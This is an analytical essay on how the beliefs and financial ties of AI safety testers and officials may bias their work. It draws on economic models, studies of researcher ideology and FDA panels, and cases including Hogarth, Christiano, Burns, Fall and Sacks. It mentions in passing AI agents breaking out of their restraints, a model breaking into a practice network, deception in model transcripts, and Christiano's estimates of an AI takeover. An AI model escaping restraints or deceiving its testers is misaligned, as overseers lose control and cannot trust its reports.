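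A simplified example shows why disagreement might help. A minister puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 5%. She and her adviser agree that releasing a dangerous model would be ten times as bad as a delay, so each would delay a release only if they thought the chance of danger was above 10%. Unless she learns more, she will release this model. A test could settle whether it is dangerous, but running the test would take a lot of work. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, she will delay the release and take a loss of 1 instead of 10, a gain of 9. If it shows that the model is safe, she will release it as planned.

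An adviser who shares her 5% estimate expects the test to be worth 5% of 9, or 0.45. An adviser whose estimate is 30% expects it to reveal danger six times as often, so he values it at 2.7 and will put up to six times as much effort into it. If the effort of running the test counts as a loss of 2 for the adviser, only the more worried one will run it.

Disagreement helps here because the adviser opposes what the minister is about to do. An adviser who put the risk at 1% would make even less effort than one who shared the minister's view. If the minister put the risk at 30% and were about to delay, the test would be useful only if it cleared the model and so prevented an unnecessary delay. An optimist would then have the most reason to run it.

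| Adviser's estimate of danger | Value of the test to the adviser if the minister is about to release | Value if she is about to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 0.40 |

The differences are much smaller in the last column because wrongly delaying a safe model costs only 1.

Whether the minister benefits from the adviser's effort depends on whose time it takes. She values the test at 0.45, so she gains if he runs it in his evenings. If he uses 2 units' worth of government staff time, she would think he had wasted most of it, though he would think it well spent. In Che and Kartik's basic model, the burden falls on the adviser.

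They also let the decision-maker choose from a continuous range, and disagreement in either direction then increases effort. Suppose the minister thinks developers should test a model for 4 weeks before release, the adviser thinks 12, and both agree to give a planned study half the weight in their final view. The adviser expects the study to support 12 weeks, which would move the minister to 8 and halve the gap between them. The minister expects it to support 4 weeks and leave her view unchanged. Each expects the study to support their own view, so both are happy for it to go ahead.

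The model measures the harm from a wrong decision by the square of the error, so the adviser's expected gain from a study whose results everyone will see is:

gain = reduction in uncertainty + *μ*² − (1 − *ρ*)²*μ*²

Here *μ* is the initial gap between the two opinions and *ρ* is the weight given to the study. With a weight of one half, the part that comes from persuasion is 64 − 16 = 48 for a gap of 8 weeks, but only 3 for a gap of 2 weeks. An adviser who already agrees with the minister gains nothing from persuasion, only from the reduction in uncertainty.

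A difference in values alone does not make an adviser work harder. If he shares the minister's estimate of the danger but wants a stricter rule because he cares more about the harm, he has no reason to expect a study to persuade her. He may still work harder if he also thinks the danger is greater than she does, since his values and beliefs then both favour a stricter rule.

Che and Kartik also found that the decision-maker should not hand the decision to the adviser. An adviser who can simply impose 12 weeks no longer has to persuade anyone, so he makes less effort to find evidence. On this reasoning, someone much more worried than the minister is more useful as her adviser than as her replacement, and so is someone much less worried.

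### What the adviser may hide

An adviser who cares about the decision may also be tempted to withhold some results. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 12% chance that a model is dangerous and the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance. Both would delay the model if the chance were above 10%, so the minister plans to delay. The adviser then runs a weak test that flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the model passes. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is 30/90, or one third, which lowers the minister's estimate to 4.3%, below the threshold, and the adviser's to 12.5%, still above it.

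If he reports the result, she will release a model that he still thinks is too dangerous. If he says nothing and she suspects nothing, she will delay. He therefore gains by withholding the result, even though they both want to delay dangerous models and release safe ones.

An optimistic adviser is also tempted to withhold evidence. Suppose a minister who is about to release a model puts the risk at 8%, and her adviser puts it at 1%. A weak warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her estimate to 20.7% and his to 2.9%, so she would delay the release and he would think the delay a mistake. His silence could be more dangerous than a pessimist's, because it would hide a warning.

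A minister who knows her adviser's views can allow for the chance that he is hiding a result. In the first case, she knows that the worried adviser would have reported a flag, so if he is silent, either he has no result or the model passed. If she thinks there was a 60% chance that he had finished the test, his silence lowers her estimate from 12% to 7.8%, and she releases the model. Hiding a pass works only if she thinks that chance was below about 30%. Her suspicion also hurts an honest adviser who has no result yet, which gives him another reason to get one.

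Advisers who disagree with a decision-maker search harder for evidence but report less of what they find. In Che and Kartik's model, a decision-maker should choose an adviser who agrees with her if the amount of evidence is fixed. When the amount depends on the adviser's effort, she does better with one who disagrees at least a little, because a small disagreement makes him work harder and leads him to hide very little. This result doesn't support pairing a minister who puts the risk from AI at 1% with an adviser who puts it at 50%.

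A duty to disclose all test results would stop the withholding. According to Che and Kartik, it would also reduce effort somewhat, since advisers would no longer need results to avoid suspicion. The bigger problem in the example is that the worried adviser might never run the test. He estimates that a delay would bring a loss of 1. If he runs the weak test and reports whatever it shows, he expects a loss of 1.18, because the model would probably pass and the minister would release it. The minister estimates that the test would cut the expected loss from 1 to 0.53, so she wants it run. A duty to disclose therefore needs to come with a list of tests that the adviser must run.

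A second tester helps most if their views differ from the first tester's. An optimist would gladly run the test that the worried adviser avoids, while the adviser would look for dangers that the optimist ignores. But each may also leave the work to the other. In the earlier example, the worried adviser valued the decisive test at 2.7. If another team has a 50% chance of getting the answer, his own work is worth only 1.35 to him, less than the 2 he would pay to run the test, so he stops. The minister then has a 50% chance of a result instead of a certainty. Giving the two teams different tests, or requiring both to finish, would avoid this.

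How the minister treats evidence matters too. Che and Kartik consider a decision-maker who ignores evidence that conflicts with her opinion. An adviser with very different views will expect her to ignore his evidence, so he has less reason to collect it. He also has less reason if she doesn't know how competent he is, because she may take an alarming result as a sign that he made a mistake. A new testing body without a track record might therefore do better with advisers whose views are closer to the minister's.

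### Who bothers to become an expert

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models why officials might become experts. Its "zealots" care about policy, while its "slackers" care only about their own pay and effort. The terms are less critical than they sound. A zealot can be someone who badly wants a successful AI industry as well as someone worried about AI risk, and a slacker may do everything in the job description.

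In the model, a legislature decides how much freedom to give an official. The official decides whether to acquire expertise, makes policy within those limits, and then chooses whether to stay for a second period. Expertise is costly to acquire, and the legislature can't pay extra for it. By the second period, outside jobs pay more.

Suppose that learning the job costs an official 15, that a zealot values making well-informed policy at 10 a year, and that the outside job pays 3 more in the second year. A slacker would spend 15 and get nothing back, so slackers learn nothing and leave for the better-paid job. A zealot who stays gets 10 in the first year and 7 in the second, after allowing for the lost pay, and 17 is more than 15. But if the zealot thinks there is less than about a 70% chance of keeping the job for the second year, learning is no longer worth it. (The full model also accounts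 for who would replace the zealot.)

According to Gailmard and Patty, the legislature can have either officials who know little and soon leave, or experts who use their freedom to move policy toward what they want. It can't have neutral experts, because people who don't care about the policy have no reason to learn enough about it. A government that wants officials to understand AI risk would have to accept that they care what happens to AI companies, and give them secure jobs and some influence.

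In the model, a zealot has less reason to stay at an agency full of zealots, because a replacement would probably be a zealot too and would do the same work. A tester whose colleagues are equally worried can therefore take a job elsewhere with a clearer conscience than one who is the only person looking for deception.

Gailmard and Patty assume that at least part of an official's expertise loses its value outside government, which fits AI badly. Knowledge of how ministers read a risk assessment does lose its value, but a person who learns to break a model's safeguards can sell that skill to a developer. A slacker might therefore learn the job thoroughly in order to leave for a private employer. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled pay and promotion in public agencies and found that quite different policies separate slackers from zealots when private employers value what officials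 have learned. A tester who hopes to join a developer may be competent and free of strong views, but has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### Officials who dislike the companies they test

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that in some jobs an official who is hostile to the people a decision affects will decide better than a neutral one would.

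Whether strong views make an official better or worse depends on whether the official wants accurate decisions. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about patients will work hard to get the diagnosis right. But someone who has cheated on his taxes would prefer a careless inspector, and an inspector who sympathised with him would have a reason not to look closely. People also complain selectively. In an example from the 2004 working paper, a customer who gets the wrong change points out the mistake only if she is short.

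A developer often gains from an official's carelessness, because it appeals against refusals and never against approvals. Suppose half of its models are safe and it wants approval for all of them. A careless official misjudges 30% of both the safe and the unsafe models, and a careful one misjudges 10%. Each would approve half of the models. If the developer then gets half of the mistaken refusals overturned, it has approval for 57.5% of its models under the careless official and 52.5% under the careful one. This gives officials who wish the developer well a reason to be careless and officials who dislike it a reason to be careful.

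The comparison with tax cheats is limited, because some disasters would also hurt the developer. It presumably wants to know whether its model will wipe its own servers, even if it cares less about harm to strangers. Prendergast also assumes officials report whatever they find. In practice, a hostile official could avoid the work of investigating by refusing every model, and no amount of extra effort would make up for that.

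Hostility to a company is different from a belief about AI. An official can think there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone and still like the people who build it. Courts treat personal hostility much more severely than general views, so a government that hired officials because they disliked a developer would probably lose its cases against that developer.

Prendergast's model also implies that when an employer can't tell what applicants want and pay is modest, the job attracts people from both extremes. Some apply because they share the employer's aims and others because they hope to frustrate them, while people with milder views stay away. A testing body might therefore attract both researchers who want to expose dangerous models and industry enthusiasts who want to protect developers from those researchers. Higher pay doesn't necessarily help, because it also attracts people with little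 interest in doing the job well.

Prendergast concedes that some people won't take part in work they object to, even if they could do a lot of good there. A pacifist, for example, doesn't usually join the army to reduce its use of force. Someone who thinks AI safety testing is pointless may likewise not apply to a safety institute, in which case most applicants would be people worried about AI risk.

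### The same data and different answers

These models predict how much effort officials make and what they report. One way to study the separate question of whether people's views affect their analysis is to give many researchers the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after the organisers had recorded every decision they could identify. The researchers' expertise and expectations did not explain it either, according to *The replication crisis* (2022), a University of Luxembourg release.

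Breznau later reached a different conclusion about researchers' views in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), written with the economist George Borjas. Before the analysis began, the organisers had asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used these answers to compare 71 of the teams, which had produced 1,253 estimates. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% showed a statistically significant negative effect of immigration on support for social programmes, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams.

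The two groups' average estimates hardly differed in the raw data. After adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau found a gap as large as the one between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the results. Five choices the teams made explained about two thirds of the gap, including whether to count the immigrants already in a country or those arriving each year. Other participants reviewed the methods without seeing the results and rated the teams with moderate views highest.

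Borjas and Breznau say the original analysis missed this pattern because it compared teams while holding their methods fixed, which hides any effect that people's views have on their results through their choice of method. A study of AI testers could make the same mistake by comparing how much danger worried and relaxed testers report on the same test, since the two groups might choose different tests.

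But the finding may be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, attribute it partly to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. When they included those estimates, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and their conclusions stood.

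Each side had also tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect in 88% of them, using a fairly lenient standard of significance. Their critics ran 84 and found no effect in 81 of them, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Two pairs of competent researchers had analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions, much as researchers had in the original experiment.

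The effect of ideology seems to me too fragile to rely on, particularly since only nine teams were anti-immigration.

The variation between teams is much better established, and it could easily be greater among AI testers, who choose what data to collect as well as how to analyse it. But some of their results, such as whether a model broke into a practice network, leave little room for interpretation.

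Borjas and Breznau wrote in City Journal that half of the participants wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. They warned that a scientific consensus can itself be biased. Combining many teams' results helps less if nearly all of the teams start with similar views.

A testing institute could run a similar experiment on its own staff. It would record their estimates of AI risk, give everyone the same ambiguous model transcripts, and compare how many each person classed as deception. It would also have to let some staff design their own tests to find out whether beliefs affect the choice of tests.

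### Money and votes on drug panels

The evidence about financial ties is better, and most of it comes from the FDA's advisory panels. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie, Almeida et al., 2006) examined 221 panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA rarely excluded anyone. The link between conflicts and votes was weak. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the outcome at any meeting.

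Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) compares 15 years of votes by members with different kinds of financial ties. She estimated that members with no ties had a 52% chance of voting for a company's drug, compared with 63% for members whose only ties were to that company. For members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's, the figure was 84%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such leaning.

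Companies may invite doctors who already like their drugs, so the money may not have caused the votes. Neither study measured what members believed beforehand or whether they voted correctly, so we cannot tell whether money or belief has more influence. Still, the pattern suggests a government should worry more about a tester with a tie to one developer than about one who has consulted for several. It is less clear what the studies imply about a tester with ties to a safety nonprofit, which has no product under review.

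An AI official may also have more influence than a panel member. Lurie and colleagues found that the conflicted votes did not change the majority's decision, but no one can outvote a lone tester who decides that a deleted log file was an accident.

### Officials who disagree with their leaders

Che and Kartik's adviser works harder because he disagrees with the minister. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu found nearly the opposite in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched the personnel records of American federal officials from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then looked at officials who manage government contracts. When the presidency changed hands, some of these officials went from sharing the president's party to opposing it, or the reverse, so the researchers could compare the same person's work in both situations.

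Contracts went over budget by about 8% more when the official managing them and the president belonged to different parties. For example, an overrun of $100,000 would instead be about $108,000. The researchers' evidence suggested that this was because officials were less motivated when they served a president they opposed.

The two findings are compatible, because a contract manager has little opportunity to persuade the president. Disagreement gives an adviser a reason to work only if the adviser thinks somebody will listen. A worried AI tester might resemble Che and Kartik's adviser if a sceptical minister reads the tester's reports, or the contract managers if the reports go unread. The same would be true of an optimist working for an alarmed minister.

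An 8% difference in overruns is also fairly small, and most of the officials presumably still did their jobs competently. The figure is hard to apply to AI testing, which has no equivalent of a budget to measure mistakes against. Party registration is also a poor guide to views on AI, since both American parties include people who fear it and people who think the fears are overblown.

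## How governments have treated the views and ties of AI officials

Britain and the United States have both given government AI jobs to people with well-known views on AI risk, ties to AI companies, or both. This section covers five of them: Ian Hogarth in Britain, and Paul Christiano, Collin Burns, Chris Fall and David Sacks in the United States. Critics often objected to an official's views and ties together, although the evidence for one objection was usually much stronger than for the other.

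### Ian Hogarth

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later that year became the AI Safety Institute. Two months earlier he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". Ministers praised his commercial experience and industry connections in the notice of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They did not mention the essay, and the notice did not limit his role because of his opinions.

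They took his investments much more seriously. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, four of them fell within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, the image-generation company Stability AI, and two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera, that work on AI safety and security. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also his stake in another AI company, Faculty, although the department thought it was out of scope. He still had shares in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from them.

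Under an unusual condition of the sales, Hogarth received what the shares were worth when he became chair, whatever their value when he sold them. If a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 a year later, he would get £100,000, so he could not profit from anything the taskforce did in between.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside interests. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund, but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The department's register doesn't give the size of his stakes or the dates of the sales, though the fixed price makes the dates less important. The public therefore has to rely on officials' word that the arrangement worked.

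The campaign group The Citizens complained in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that the people running British AI policy were "so cosy with Big Tech" that they neglected existing harms such as biased algorithms and election disinformation. The group objected to the belief that future AI deserves so much attention, and attributed that belief to company ties.

Hogarth declared his financial ties to AI companies, but it is much less clear that they produced his views. He owned part of Anthropic when he publicly asked it and its competitors to slow down, which seems unlikely to have raised the value of his shares. His stakes in Conjecture and Lakera are harder to rule out as an influence, because public alarm about AI could have brought those companies more business. By making him give up both kinds of investment, the department dealt with his financial interests without having to decide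 whether he was right about the danger.

### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

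The month before, VentureBeat had reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers founded a group whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many followers now work on AI safety because they think advanced AI could destroy humanity. Longtermism, an offshoot, prioritizes humanity's long-term future.

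The report of a revolt rests on two anonymous sources who, according to VentureBeat, had direct knowledge of the situation. It does not give the number of people who threatened to resign, and it is unclear whether the sources worked at NIST. Nobody seems to have resigned publicly over the appointment. Some staff probably objected, but the evidence doesn't support calling it a revolt.

One of the sources also alleged that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone. That complaint was about procedure, and staff could have made it about an appointee with any view of AI risk. Members of Congress from both parties had already criticised NIST's procedures in December 2023, for failing to announce a competition for planned research grants.

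The objection changed as other outlets repeated it. VentureBeat's sources had complained about effective altruism, a movement Christiano was associated with. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which reproduces an article from the technology site Ars Technica, attributed the staff's anger to his "AI doomer" views and gave his estimate as a 50% chance of "doom". A reader could easily conclude that government scientists had objected to that estimate. But belonging to effective altruism is a poor guide to how likely someone thinks doom is, because much of the movement's money goes to causes such as malaria nets, and many worried AI researchers have no connection with it.

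### What Christiano had estimated

The 50% figure came from a 2023 podcast, in which Christiano said there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover that ends with humans dying, and that the overall chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level might be closer to 50-50. In a blog post on "doom" that year, he gave more precise estimates of 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. His 46% estimate was for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that period, which includes outcomes that most people survive.

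Christiano's closest equivalent to Irving's figure was 20% or less, though both men are associated with 50%. Nearly half of Christiano's figure came from causes other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war.

The government defended Christiano's appointment on his qualifications. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo called him and four other appointees "the best in their fields", and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, expected them to help establish a science of measuring AI safety. Neither commented on effective altruism or on his estimates of AI risk.

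Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation outside government, offered a more specific defence. He told VentureBeat that President Biden's order on AI had asked the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that he thought Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists, because NIST was used to measuring things that exist and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best people.

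Christiano's main task was to design and run tests of whether advanced models had capabilities that threatened national security. Someone who dismissed the risk of human extinction altogether could want the same tests.

### Christiano in office and at OpenAI

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano worked in government on evaluating advanced models and on ways to reduce their risks. He stayed on after the Trump administration replaced Biden's and renamed the institute, and became a senior technical adviser. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, describes the American testing effort as "largely hidden", so outsiders can't tell whether his pessimism affected the results.

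He kept a role under an administration whose senior officials were openly hostile to effective altruism by September 2026, which is some evidence that his superiors were satisfied with him. Forlini quotes a Department of War post, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and an under secretary who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Either these officials distinguished a useful tester from a movement they disliked, or they were unaware of him.

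That month Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also be a director of the company, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which TechCrunch reports has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. He now has a share in that decision, whereas the government body for which he had tested models could not stop a release.

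He explained his decision in a social media post. He saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He hoped to help OpenAI do better.

Christiano planned to remain a government adviser but to withdraw from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Withdrawing from all evaluations makes sense because a director of OpenAI's parent has a reason to judge Anthropic's models harshly as well as OpenAI's leniently. But it also means the government can no longer use him for the work it hired him to do. fnnews (2026), a South Korean outlet, reported suspicions that AI companies recruit people from government to influence regulation. This objection is much stronger than the one in 2024 because the board seat is a matter of record, OpenAI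 has an obvious interest in what the government does, and the concern would be the same if Christiano thought AI was harmless.

In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. This is hard to compare with his 2023 figures, because he gave no percentage and the earlier figures depended on when powerful AI arrived. Still, he seems to have become more worried about the next few years. A change of mind by someone who has spent two years testing models deserves some weight. But in September he based his concern on public evidence from recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their restraints, so others can examine that evidence without relying on his position.

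### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the American institute, by then renamed CAISI. He was gone within days, and there are two accounts of why.

The Washington Post reported that the White House had pushed Burns out, reportedly after four days. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, summarises the Post as reporting that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. But the Commerce Department told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

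The accounts agree that the government picked Burns and then dropped him, but disagree about whether he had started the job. The department gave no reason, so they don't really disagree about why he was dropped. The Post's explanation is plausible given the timing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. It is a little strange that the White House needed to "realise" where Burns had worked, since his LinkedIn profile showed he had been at Anthropic since December 2024.

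Neither account mentions his views on AI risk. Burns has published research on how people might supervise AI models more capable than themselves, so he probably takes the problem of controlling such models seriously. But there is no public evidence that anyone in the White House objected to that, and an Anthropic engineer who was optimistic about AI risk would have posed the same political difficulty.

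A government can have good reasons not to put someone in charge of testing a developer they have just left. Under the American impartiality rule, Burns would normally have had to stay out of matters involving Anthropic for a year after leaving, and any shares he kept would have raised a more serious problem under the criminal statute. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, so a director who can't work on matters involving one of them can't do a good part of the job. Those reasons would apply equally to a recruit from OpenAI or Google, but if the Post is right, the White House objected to Anthropic in particular.

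### Chris Fall's three months

Critics had much less to object to in Fall's background. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He had not come from an AI developer, and neither his supporters nor his critics seem to have treated his views on AI risk as important.

Fall resigned in July after about three months as CAISI director (Mitchell, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. MeriTalk called Fall the second CAISI director to resign in three months, counting Burns as the first.

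During Fall's brief tenure, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's new models because it feared people could use them for hacking. It lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. Anthropic called its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" and said that the centre's researchers had tested them and agreed.

The centre also seems to have had little influence on some of the administration's larger decisions. NDTV reports that in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and included the centre's parent department but not CAISI itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, adds that Trump had signed a scaled-back order that asked developers to submit models for voluntary review instead of requiring tests. Either might frustrate a director, but nothing published connects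 them with Fall's decision to leave. His case suggests that a government can find someone with no contentious views or ties and still fail to keep him.

### David Sacks and his investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and prominent sceptic about AI danger, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. In September 2026, when he co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, he said of public alarm about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation in protest had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

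Sacks joined the government with a large portfolio of technology investments and kept his job at his firm, Craft Ventures. The criminal statute on financial interests would have barred him from much of his government work. But the statute allows waivers when an official's interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's service, and the White House gave him two, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

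He and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to him personally. In June, Axios (2025) reported from a White House memo that he was also selling stakes in large AI companies such as Meta and xAI. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest.

That percentage depends on which companies count as AI interests. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) examined his disclosures and found that he still had stakes, directly or through Craft, in 449 companies with ties to AI. The waiver had classified 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Forty-one of the 449 had "AI" in their names.

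The newspaper's count probably includes some ordinary software companies that advertise an AI feature, as most now do. But the White House's classification is hard to defend as a guide to future conflicts of interest. According to the waiver itself, many of the software companies were likely to use AI in their core business eventually, and Sacks was helping to write policy for when they did.

The public filings don't include the value of the AI stakes he kept or the dates he sold the others. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, his remaining investments in private companies made up less than 3.8% of his total investments. For someone with $1 billion invested, that could be as much as $38 million.

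### The criticism and his reply

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She thought they lacked any rigorous analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position.

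Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". Serving may well have cost him money, since technology investments can rise a lot after someone sells them, but we can't tell from that whether the investments he kept affected his advice.

Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The text of the cryptocurrency waiver, which Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), is less definite. According to the waiver, the White House consulted the ethics office, as the law requires, but the decision belonged to "the agency", which in this case was the White House itself. Warren asked whether the ethics office had supported the waiver. The office does seem to have given substantive advice on the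 AI investments, since a spokeswoman for Sacks said it had determined that he should sell stakes in some types of company but not others.

Critics had good evidence from Sacks's own filings that he held the investments, but only circumstantial evidence that they influenced him. He pushed for a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and for an order challenging state laws on AI, and both helped the industry he had invested in. But his enthusiasm for AI may have come before the investments, and he might have supported the same policies even if he had owned no shares.

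Individual examples are also inconclusive. Sacks had a stake in Anduril, a defence company that won a $159 million Army contract two months after the administration published an AI plan he had helped to write. Anduril pointed out that it had worked with the Army before the plan existed. His spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal. However, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) asserts that he had invested in the company that builds Nvidia's chips, though it doesn't give the size of the stake.

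Members of Congress also questioned how long he could stay. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep working at Craft but limited him to 130 days of government work a year. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within the limit. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his term ended in March 2026 because of the limit.

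Sacks remained influential afterwards. In May, Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks relayed the industry's concerns about it, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, describes a report that Trump officials had privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation.

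A few people objected to Sacks's views. Some White House colleagues feared that chips sold to the Emirates would end up in China. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence, had attacked Sacks's conflicts of interest in the New York Times, but he told the public radio network NPR, "My bigger problem is his judgment." Bannon thought Sacks cared only about the industry's dominance and not about public safety, an objection that selling every share would not have answered.

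### Whether optimists and pessimists faced the same test

| Official | Objection to views | Objection to ties | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth | Too little attention to existing harms | Shares in AI companies | Required sales and recusals |
| Christiano | Too pessimistic, according to later coverage | Effective altruism, then OpenAI's board | Appointed him and kept him as an adviser, with recusals |
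| Burns | None documented | Past job at Anthropic | Dropped him |
| Fall | None documented | None documented | Appointed him, and he resigned |
| Sacks | Too little concern for safety | Hundreds of technology investments | Waived the rule for what he kept |

There is no good evidence that any of the five lost a post because of a belief about AI risk. Hogarth and Christiano got their jobs after publicly expressing serious concern, and Sacks got his as an enthusiast for the industry. Each man's views suited the government that appointed him. Britain was preparing to host a summit on AI safety when it chose Hogarth, while Trump wanted to remove obstacles to AI companies.

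Critics were less even-handed than governments. Many of Christiano's critics treated his pessimism as a symptom of belonging to a movement, while most of Sacks's concentrated on his money and said little about whether he was right. Some of this difference reflects the facts, since nobody had reported that Christiano owned hundreds of stakes in AI companies. Clark's criticism of the waivers would apply just as well to a pessimist who had kept 449 investments in companies that sell AI safety tools. If Sacks had owned nothing, his opponents would have had to argue with his forecasts, as Bannon did.

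Governments have differed most over officials' investments. Britain made Ian Hogarth, an investor worried about AI risk, give up his stakes in the companies his taskforce would deal with, or any gain from them. The United States let David Sacks, an investor who was not worried, keep hundreds of stakes that its AI policies might affect. The two men worked under different laws and had different jobs, so the difference may not reflect favouritism towards optimists. Hogarth's taskforce dealt with a fairly small group of companies, so he could sell his shares in them or stay out of particular decisions. Sacks advised on nearly everything to do with AI, and a recusal wide enough to cover his investments would have left him with little to do.

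Sacks was advising on policies that could help or hurt the whole AI industry, and someone with shares in 449 AI companies has an interest in the industry as a whole. Pham-Kanter found that drug advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no bias towards any one of them, but those advisers were voting on one company's product, so the finding offers little reassurance about the number of Sacks's investments.

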